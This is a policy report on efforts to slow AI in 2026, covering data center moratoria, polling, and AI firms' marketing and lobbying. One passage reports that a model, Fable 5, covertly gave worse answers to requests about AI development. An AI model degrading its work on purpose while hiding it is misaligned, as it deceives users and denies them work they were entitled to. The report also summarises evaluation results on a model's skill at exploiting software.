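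Those laws let a judge order a company to stop an unfair practice, so the nonprofits do not have to wait for Congress. But they do have to show that they have the right to sue. California requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, although its supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organization can qualify if it had to divert resources to respond to the practice. The nonprofits also bear the burden of proof, which supporters of a prohibition want to place on the companies. The executives' warnings help because they make it hard for the companies to deny that the danger exists, but a judge would still have to decide that building a risky product is unfair even though no law forbids it.

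Even a complete victory would bind only the five defendants. The judge would also have to define "the most advanced" models and say when work could resume, without the technical staff that the Sanders and Casar bill would give a new department. The case was still in its opening stage in early December, and no court had ordered any of the companies to stop.

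## Moratoria on data centers and what the public says about AI

By early December 2026, hundreds of American towns, cities and counties had stopped companies from building data centers, though no American court or legislature had stopped a company from training a frontier model. Data centers are warehouses of computers that train and run AI models and also handle other work, such as streaming and online storage. Local officials mostly object to their noise and their use of electricity and water, so people with no opinion about superintelligence can support these moratoria. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders cited the local moratoria when he proposed a national one, with the stated purpose of ensuring "the safety of humanity".

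### How many places have stopped building

Published counts of local moratoria rose quickly during 2026, but they differ. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reported more than 100 in March. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, according to Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*. In October, ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) counted nearly 500 places with a moratorium or a ban. Later that month, an audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis covered more than 300 local moratoria. The figure of nearly 500 includes permanent bans, which may explain part of the gap. Some tallies also include measures that have not passed. Ortiz (2026), in *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, found at least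 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans "passed or proposed" in California since June.

Most local moratoria are short. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted one for four months in August while officials wrote zoning rules. The Memphis council rejected an 18-month moratorium on a 6-to-6 tie, then passed a 135-day one by 7 votes to 5. Greenwood (2026) reported in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* that Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 30, 2027. Boise, Idaho, temporarily banned new "mega data centers" in November, although no company had applied to build one. Data Center Watch (2026) reported in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that such preventive action has become common. It is easier to take before a developer has bought land and promised jobs.

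Statewide moratoria are much rarer. Maine's legislature approved one earlier in the year, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, links that veto to a turn toward ballot measures, which bypass governors. According to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026), legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict new data centers by July. The two large states that acted, New York and Texas, did so by order of their governors.

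### New York's order

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14, 2026. Developers had been asking to connect large new data centers to the grid faster than the state could plan for them. As of May, requests for nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting, more than 8 of which had arrived in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The queue overstates future demand because developers often file requests for projects they never build, but officials could not tell by how much.

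The order applies to data centers that can draw at least 50 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes use. It requires the state's environmental department to stop processing certain permits for building or expanding them, such as those for air pollution, water use and work in wetlands.

| Feature | What the order provides |
|---|---|
| Applications affected | Those the department had not declared complete before July 14 |
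| Exempt facilities | Those used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including the state's own Empire AI project |
| Local permits | Not affected |
| Lifting condition | A final statement of data centers' environmental impact across the state, with findings |
| Deadline for that statement | None in the order |

A large project that needs only local permits may still go ahead, even though headlines called the pause a statewide moratorium, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) points out. The pause can also apply to a project already under construction if the department had not yet declared its application complete. A broader bill that the state Assembly passed in June would have exempted projects already under construction but covered much smaller data centers, with some requirements starting at one megawatt.

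Reports differ on how long the order lasts. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) described a block of up to a year. The law firm reads the order as lasting until officials finish the impact statement, so any delay in the statement would extend the pause, and developers can do little to speed up the work.

The condition for lifting the moratorium is still more practical than most conditions proposed for AI models. Officials have to describe energy demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on poorer communities, which they can do without predicting how a new technology will behave. They also have to hold a technical conference on grid connections by December 31, 2026, and publish a proposal by February 12, 2027. But *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* (Randolph, 2026) reports that detailed figures for individual data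 centers are often missing or inconsistent. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell interviewed for the article, called data and transparency "the hardest part".

The order put at least one named project in doubt, TeraWulf's planned data center in Lansing, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Hochul Signs Moratorium on Data Center Permitting* (2026). The headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value of the affected projects at $10 billion. New York will lose that amount only if developers cancel or move the projects instead of waiting.

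### A pause ordered before an election

Texas went further than New York on paper, although its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had once promoted the state as the "epicenter of AI development". In August Abbott ordered regulators and the grid operator to audit every data center that wanted to connect to the grid, and halted approvals until the audits were finished, as Cobler and Martinez (2026) reported in *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed*. In September he also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers. Cobler (2026) described this as the latest in a series of steps before the November election in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*.

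In October Public Citizen listed more than a dozen data center plans that were still moving through the agency. At least six had received new permits for stormwater runoff, which builders need before they can clear land. A day later the agency said it had suspended those permits, according to Foxhall (2026), in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*. Data centers are among the most visible parts of AI development, and the state had full authority over the permits, but outsiders still had to search the agency's records to find that plans were advancing. Training runs are much less visible, so a pause on them would need much closer inspection.

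Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had urged him to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

### The ballot measures of November 2026

*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters decided 41 local measures about data centers on November 3, and that 40 of the results favored limits. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of some new projects, including data centers. In 27 of the 40, voters approved new limits or statements of opposition, including five full bans in California, Florida and Ohio, and 12 partial bans in Kansas, Maine and Ohio. In most of the other 13, voters rejected proposals that would have encouraged development. By November 4, 47 measures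 had reached a vote that year, and 46 of the results favored limits.

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five other Ohio communities that approved outright bans, while Bonatesta counts three, probably because the two classify some bans differently. All seven measures in Illinois also went against data centers, although some were nonbinding advisory questions.

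The result is lopsided, but these places are not a random sample of the country. A question about data centers usually reaches a local ballot because a project, or a rumor of one, has already caused a dispute. Residents of a town that welcomes its data center have little reason to collect signatures. The votes are good evidence that opposition wins where people have organized it, in Kansas and Florida as well as in California and Illinois, but not evidence of how a typical American town would vote.

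### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a national bill, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, on March 25, 2026, almost six months before Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence. The moratorium would immediately stop the construction of AI data centers above 20 megawatts, less than half of New York's threshold. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, all Democrats.

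The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws to ensure that AI is "safe and effective", that workers share in its economic gains, and that it does not raise electricity prices, harm communities or destroy the environment. No law could literally ensure all of this. Economists would disagree for years about whether AI had raised a particular electricity bill, and no method exists today for proving a frontier model safe. In practice Congress would decide when its own legislation was good enough, so it could easily end the moratorium once it agreed on a law. The moratorium could become permanent if Congress failed to agree.

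The sponsors described the first condition differently in March and June. The March announcement said the safeguards should protect "the future of humanity". The corresponding passage in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, refers to "long-term economic and social stability", which is closer to people's worries about their jobs.

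The bill would also ban exports of American AI computing equipment to countries without comparable safeguards. This addresses the objection that companies would build in the Persian Gulf or Southeast Asia instead. But few countries have laws that meet the bill's conditions, so the ban would apply to many American allies as well as rivals. It would not affect chips already abroad or chips that Chinese firms make for themselves. Unless China agreed to similar limits, it could keep building while the United States and its allies stopped.

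The House version would also make data center operators report their finances, water and energy use, wastewater, and workers' pay. Congress could pass this reporting requirement alone, and it would supply some of the data that New York lacks. Neither version has become law, and most Democrats have not signed on. Like the superintelligence bill, both will lapse in January 2027 and could face a veto if reintroduced.

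### What people object to

According to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026), the main concerns behind the November votes were electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI construction. Opponents of the same data center may want different things, and many of their complaints could be remedied without affecting AI development.

| Complaint | What might satisfy it | Would AI development slow? |
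|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | Developers pay for new power lines and power stations | Slightly, because building costs more |
| Water use | Cooling systems that recycle water, though these can use much more energy | Hardly |
| Noise and diesel fumes | Sites far from homes, limits on backup generators | Hardly |
| Tax breaks for rich companies | Repeal of the exemptions | Slightly |
| Loss of jobs to AI | Limits on how employers use AI, or help for workers | Depends on the limits |
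| Fear of AI itself | Proof of safety, or a stop to training | Yes |

Tax breaks were a strong theme in Texas, where the projected cost of the state's sales tax exemption for data centers is approaching $3.3 billion. An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters connected the tax breaks with the closing of their schools. These voters might accept the same data center if it paid full taxes.

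Fear for jobs is harder to separate from fear of AI. Supporters of data centers usually cite the construction jobs they bring, while opponents worry about the jobs that the computers will replace. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in August 2025, 71 percent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61 percent were concerned about the electricity it needs. Many people evidently have both worries, so a vote against a data center does not show which one mattered more.

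Local governments have good reason to record only complaints about land and utilities, because their legal powers cover zoning and building permits. Marshalltown's list of issues to study includes wastewater, noise and traffic safety, and does not mention superintelligence. The official reasons for a moratorium may therefore understate how much residents fear AI, while a national politician's speeches may overstate it.

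### Whether fewer buildings would slow AI

SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of data center construction, checked the local moratoria project by project. Companies had planned about 21 gigawatts of data centers in the affected areas, but SemiAnalysis expected delays at only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). It expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027. SemiAnalysis did not include the Texas permit pause, which could affect far more capacity than any town's moratorium.

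Most moratoria on data centers did not delay planned projects, because of where they applied, which permits they covered or how long they lasted. Boise's applies in a city where nobody had applied to build a data center. New York's exempts projects whose state applications were already complete. A four-month moratorium like Marshalltown's can end before a developer with a three-year schedule needs its next permit.

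If all 2.3 gigawatts had been due in 2027, the delays would remove about 6 percent of that year's new capacity. Total capacity would end the year about 3 percent below plan, and reach the planned level about two weeks late, if it would otherwise have doubled that year. The effect on frontier models would probably be smaller, because a company short of chips can reduce the number of customers it serves before it cuts back on training.

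Ordinary construction problems can cause longer delays. SemiAnalysis expects one Oracle site not to open until 2029 because of a missing gas pipeline and the regulation that followed.

A national moratorium would have a larger effect than a local one, since developers could not move to the next county. But companies with a fixed stock of chips could still train better models every year, because training efficiency improves by an estimated factor of six annually. If the stock would otherwise have doubled each year, a gain that now takes 12 months would take about 17. Efficiency might also improve more slowly, because researchers need chips for their experiments. But companies could replace old chips with better ones inside existing buildings, unless the law treated that as an expansion.

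Size limits also leave developers able to do large training runs. A data center just under New York's 50-megawatt limit could hold roughly 35,000 H100 chips. At half their top speed, these could perform 10^25 operations in about a week, enough to reach the threshold in Sanders's superintelligence bill. Developers could also split a large project into several smaller, connected ones, although training across separate sites is harder.

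Little good evidence exists so far on how many projects have moved because of a moratorium. Delays are visible in construction schedules, but a developer that chooses another state may never announce the site it gave up. When rules vary from town to town, developers naturally move projects elsewhere in the United States, which leaves the national total almost unchanged. Biotechnology companies stayed in Cambridge in the 1970s and 1980s partly to be near MIT and Harvard. Data centers have no such tie to a particular city, though they do need power and fast network connections, which are scarce. As more places refuse data centers, the remaining sites become more expensive, so hundreds of small moratoria might eventually slow construction even though each one moves only a single building.

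The best reasons for a local moratorium are local. It can give a town time to write noise limits or negotiate who pays for a power line. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that moratoria work only if officials use the time to gather data and bring residents, legislators and companies together. A town acting alone can do almost nothing to delay dangerous AI, though its moratorium might show national politicians that restrictions win votes.

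### What surveys find

Surveys include people who don't live near a data center, and for several years they have found that many Americans worry about AI. The nonpartisan Pew Research Center regularly asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2025, half of the 5,023 American adults surveyed were more concerned and 10 percent were more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and 52 percent in 2023.

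Other pollsters ask about policy, and some work for groups that want limits on AI. YouGov surveyed American voters in 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. The Future of Life Institute commissioned the poll it published with its 2025 statement on superintelligence. A few weeks after that institute's 2023 letter, Rethink Priorities, a research group close to effective altruism, asked about a pause. Gallup asked about safety rules in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American technological competitiveness and so has no obvious interest in finding support for a slowdown. Bowling Green State University ran the October 2026 poll of Ohioans.

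| What the pollster asked about | Who answered, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI development down or speeding it up | 1,001 US voters, July 2023 (YouGov) | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| A pause on certain kinds of AI research | 2,444 US adults, April 2023 (Rethink Priorities) | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 (Gallup) | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop as fast as possible |
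| Whether and how to develop superhuman AI | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | 64% not until proven safe, or never; 5% fast and without regulation |
| A temporary ban on building new data centers | Ohioans, October 2026 (Bowling Green) | 71% in favor |

Public support is highest for rules and lower for a halt. The two results from 2023 suggest that about a fifth of the public may favor slower AI development but not a pause, though differences between the samples could account for some of the gap. A pause means that certain work stops, while "slow down" does not refer to any specific action. Gallup's question does not specify how much slower development would be, and it combines AI safety with data security, which almost everyone wants.

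The 64 percent who opposed superhuman AI under present conditions include both people who would accept it after proof of safety and people who would never accept it. These groups would agree on a prohibition today but disagree about whether proof of safety should end it. The figure also does not show support for a six-month pause or for the Sanders and Casar bill, since the question described neither.

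Concern about AI is less widespread in many other countries than in the United States. Pew surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries in early 2025 and found that, in the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited and 42 percent were equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned than excited was 50 percent in the United States and Italy but 16 percent in South Korea. In Britain, YouGov surveyed more than 2,300 adults for the campaign group ControlAI in January 2025. Eighty-seven percent supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60 percent favored outlawing AI that is smarter than humans. As in the United States, fewer people wanted the ban than the safety requirement.

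### How much weight the numbers can bear

A poll's sponsor can influence its result by choosing the questions. A question that mentions extinction will produce more support for a ban than one that mentions cancer drugs. Polls by advocates of a pause commonly mention extinction, and an industry group could easily commission one that mentions cancer drugs. A fair test would ask people whether they would still want a pause if it delayed new medicines by a year or if China did not join. Pollsters could include such a condition for a random half of the sample, and the difference between the halves would show how firm the support is.

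Many respondents also know little about the subject. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 47 percent of Americans said they had heard or read a lot about AI, and even they may not know what a training run is. Someone who answers a question about "superhuman AI" may be picturing a film robot or a better chatbot. But people can object to a company testing a dangerous product on everyone else without understanding neural networks, though they would need some technical knowledge to choose between a limit of 10^24 and 10^25 operations.

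Agreement across parties is the best reason to take the results seriously. In Pew's 2025 survey, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats, counting independents who lean toward either party, were more concerned than excited about AI. Gallup found that 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted to keep safety rules even if that slowed development, a smaller gap than on most questions about regulation. Concern also stayed nearly level between 2023 and 2025, while AI products changed a great deal, so it was not just a brief reaction to ChatGPT's release.

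Even a strong majority can have little political effect if people care more about other issues. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In 2025, about 1 percent or fewer named technology, far fewer than named the economy, immigration or the government. Many people who told pollsters that AI should slow down would probably not have changed their vote over it.

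By November 2026, data centers had turned AI into a bigger political issue. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won Ohio's Senate race, made them central to his campaign and called his opponent "the face of data centers". Democrats did well across the country, so Brown's victory does not prove that data centers decided the race. But politicians in both parties evidently expected voters to care about them, and Abbott changed his policy before the election.

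The surveys justify government safety rules for AI, and they undercut any claim that the public has agreed to development at full speed. They are much weaker support for a particular ban, because few respondents have had to weigh what they would give up. Widespread worry also doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is. A referendum on superintelligence held tomorrow would therefore be a poor measure of consent, even if the ban won easily. A panel like Cambridge's, whose members questioned experts for months before deciding, would give a better idea of what people want once they understand the trade-offs, though its answer might well be less popular than the one in the polls.

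## Marketing and lobbying by AI companies

People hear about AI's dangers and benefits partly from the companies that sell it. Critics accuse those companies of using warnings that their products are dangerous as advertising. They also accuse them of promising and reassuring so much that governments and customers stop being careful. These accusations could both be true, because companies speak to several audiences, and warnings may impress investors and buyers while reassurance may calm lawmakers.

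### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text, often coherently for a page or more, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model because people might use it to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It also withheld the training data and training code, but published a research paper and a smaller version of the model, which MIT Technology Review put at 8 percent of the full size. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote the announcement.

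Many researchers resented OpenAI's decision to withhold its full language model. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and keeping others from reproducing the work. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been easier to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

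From May, OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and shared the largest with selected researchers. A team at Cornell asked people how credible they found text written by the models. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, a small difference that made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. When OpenAI released the full model that November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

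Two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modeling, replicated GPT-2 in August, before OpenAI had released the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. OpenAI knew of five groups that had reproduced the complete model. But Hugging Face and the makers of GROVER, a similar model, followed OpenAI's example for a time and held back their large versions.

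The warning about GPT-2 was premature, since cheap synthetic spam and fake articles became a real problem only with better models. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so it had no product to advertise, but it may have gained in other ways from appearing to have dangerous secrets. It announced a for-profit arm the month after the warning and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft that July.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

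On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw.

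Anthropic gave the model to 11 large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. They would look for flaws and fix them before attackers had a similar tool. Everyone else would have to wait until Anthropic had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

Anthropic also withheld the details of many flaws that nobody had fixed yet. For these it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint of a document that does not reveal its contents. Once Anthropic releases a flaw's description, anyone can check it against the hash, so the company cannot invent the discovery afterward.

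OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compared it to building a bomb and then selling a $100 million shelter to chosen customers, though he granted that some of the safety concerns were legitimate. Anthropic planned to charge its partners for Mythos after they used up $100 million in free credits. Altman had given similar warnings himself. In 2023 he signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*.

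Other critics doubted the evidence. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* suggested that Mythos might be little more than Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, tuned to do well on a few benchmarks. In a May post quoted on bubbles.town, Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer program curl, concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing". He had signed a contract for access but never got it, and was offered a scan by someone else instead. He saw no sign that Mythos found flaws in curl better than earlier tools had. The developer Simon Willison, by contrast, thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, 2026).

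| | GPT-2, 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feared use | Fake news, spam, impersonation | Attacks on software |
| Evidence in the announcement | Text samples that OpenAI chose by hand, and benchmark scores | Several repaired flaws, fingerprints of others, and benchmark scores |
| Who could use the full model at first | Nobody outside OpenAI, then research partners | About 50 organizations |
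| Condition for wider release | Study of each smaller version | Safeguards against misuse |

### What independent tests of Mythos found

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had early access to Mythos and had tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. The institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

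The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Newport was therefore right that the older model could already do much of this work, but Mythos also improved on a test that Anthropic had not chosen.

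The simulated company network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target. Mythos failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. A month later, a newer version completed the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts and the company network simulation in six of ten, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

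In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both substantially exceeded the faster trend (The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*). Anthropic's publicity cannot explain this jump, because a competitor's model showed it too.

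Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, according to the company's own count in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws, rather than finding them, had become the bottleneck.

Anthropic's decision to end the wait is more open to suspicion than its warning, because Anthropic both set the condition for ending it and decided when that condition was met. On June 2 it wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for general access to such skills and knew of no other developer that did. About a week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that it considered sufficient.

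Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 gave worse answers when it detected requests about advanced AI development, and that users could not tell when this was happening. This safeguard might slow dangerous research, but it would also serve Anthropic's commercial interest by hindering its competitors. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a 319-page document, and researchers and developers protested within hours.

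### Criti-hype and *The AI Con*

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims but calls the technology terrible instead of wonderful. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* links the term to an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta tells investors that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns the public that Meta can control minds is repeating the company's sales pitch.

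Vinsel was mainly criticizing other scholars. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained in 2024 that they study hyped technologies that few people use yet and neglect those that already cause harm. Applying his idea to companies means accusing them of writing the criti-hype themselves.

In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, linguist Emily Bender and sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing term for several unrelated kinds of automation, and that chatbots produce plausible text without understanding it. They say that people who promise paradise and people who predict extinction are promoting the same idea, that the machines will soon be almost all-powerful. They argue that lawmakers who believe this focus on imaginary disasters and listen to the executives who claim to know how to prevent them, while companies sell unreliable software to hospitals and welfare offices.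 Bender had objected to the 2023 pause letter for similar reasons.

Bender and Hanna advise readers to ask what a system automates, who benefits, and how anyone has tested it. Those are good questions about any AI product. Their low opinion of the technology is less convincing now that a model has found flaws that experts missed for 27 years. Such a model is dangerous if misused, whether or not it understands anything.

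In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI catastrophe, and others read about present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about problems such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. The experiments did not cover lawmakers or journalists, who have limited time and might still neglect one problem for another.

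### Why a warning can be both profitable and true

A company's motive to exaggerate a danger is a reason to discount its word, but not evidence that the danger is unreal. Locksmiths profit from warning people about burglars, and in some neighborhoods the warning is accurate.

How much to discount a company's warning about its own product depends on how readily the company would give the same warning if the product were harmless. Suppose that, before any warning, an official thinks a new model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. The official also believes the company would warn 90 percent of the time about a dangerous model and 60 percent of the time about a harmless one, because warnings attract attention. Out of 100 such models, the company would warn about 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 48 of the 80 harmless ones. A warning therefore raises the chance of danger only from 20 to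 about 27 percent.

Now suppose an independent laboratory tests the model, using a test that flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones. If it flags this one too, the chance of danger rises to 77 percent. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning is why the UK institute's results deserve much more weight than Anthropic's announcement. GPT-2 was harder to judge because nobody outside OpenAI had tested the full model when the company announced it.

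A reputation for dangerous products can also hurt sales. Anthropic later disclosed a US government order to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. If the company's warnings contributed to the order, they cost it revenue, whatever their value as advertising.

### Inflated claims and the Federal Trade Commission

Companies are also accused of the opposite, promising too much, and regulators can sometimes prove this in court. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, announced "Operation AI Comply", five cases against companies that had used AI to deceive customers or help others do so. Ascend, for example, allegedly took at least $25 million from people by promising that its AI tools would earn them thousands of dollars a month from online shops. The agency brought more cases over the following year.

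| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its chatbot was the "world's first robot lawyer" | It never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer |
| Evolv | Its AI scanners could detect weapons at school entrances and ignore harmless objects | The scanners missed some weapons and flagged harmless items |
| accessiBe | Its AI tool could make any website meet accessibility standards for disabled people | The tool often failed to do so |
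| Workado | Its detector recognized AI-written text with 98 percent accuracy | Tests on general text found 53 percent |

The Evolv case shows how a false claim can weaken caution, since a school that trusts its scanners may search fewer bags. The penalties were small. DoNotPay paid $193,000 and accessiBe paid $1 million. The FTC also dropped one of the original five restrictions in December 2025, when it cancelled an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The cancellation was part of the Trump administration's effort to remove obstacles to AI.

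American advertising law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. AI sellers therefore bear a burden of proof for what they say a product does, but not for forecasts. No one can sue Amodei for believing that AI could cure most major diseases within a decade, or that it could end in disaster. The law largely doesn't cover the statements that most influence the pace of AI.

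States have begun to use consumer protection law against a frontier AI company. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors.

### Inevitability and the cost of delay

Claims that powerful AI is inevitable discourage caution even when they promise nothing about a product, because they make debating whether to build it seem pointless. Even executives who warn about AI make such claims. *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI's risks, describes the coming transition as "both turbulent and inevitable". Quartz wrote that the essay might be sincere but called its timing "marketing-grade", because Anthropic updated Claude the same day. The timing is weak evidence of a marketing motive, since AI companies update their products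 often.

Claims that AI development is inevitable can help make it so. A government that expects its rivals to build a system regardless has less reason to negotiate, and its rivals then see it racing. The industry's spending suggests that it doesn't consider the pace of AI fixed. Companies and investors would have little reason to spend tens of millions of dollars opposing rules that could not slow them, although they might still fear rules that favored their competitors.

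In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the resulting preventable deaths "a form of murder". The manifesto lists the precautionary principle among technology's enemies. Andreessen claims that the principle was invented to stop nuclear power, and he considers stopping nuclear power perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

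The studies of Germany's reactor closures support part of this argument, since replacing nuclear power with coal did kill people. But those studies compared the deaths caused by the closures with the deaths avoided. Andreessen counts the people AI might save but not those it might kill, so his conclusion follows only if the risk is close to zero. According to the break-even calculations, a year's delay can save more lives than it loses if safety work removes even a modest part of a large risk. The word "murder" is also too broad, since it would apply to Anthropic when it kept Mythos from the public and to any investor who funded a photo app instead of a cancer laboratory.

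In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay from June 2023, Marc Andreessen compared supporters of AI regulation to the "Baptists and bootleggers" of the Prohibition era. Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, and bootleggers profited from the ban. In his comparison, the bootleggers are chief executives who would gain if regulation kept out new competitors. That is a fair warning about who might write the rules. But Andreessen's own venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies, so if a financial interest were enough to refute an argument, it would refute his too.

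### The attempt to bar state AI laws

In 2025 the AI industry's allies sought a moratorium on state regulation of AI. On May 22 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz wanted federal rules to replace state ones. They argued that 50 different sets of rules would burden small companies most and help China catch up.

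Congress had no federal rules ready to replace the state laws that the ban would have blocked. The ban would have ended on a set date, whether or not Congress had passed adequate protections by then, so there might have been neither state nor federal law for up to a decade. Amodei opposed it for this reason and asked for a federal transparency standard first. Forty state attorneys general from both parties also objected.

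To fit the Senate's rules for budget bills, supporters tied the ban to federal money for broadband, so a state that regulated AI would risk losing funds. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She briefly accepted a five-year version with exceptions, then abandoned it and proposed removing the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025.

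Senators were less opposed to the idea than the margin suggests. Even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. The industry lost that vote, but in December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If the ten-year ban had passed, California could not have enforced the frontier AI law it adopted in September.

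### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

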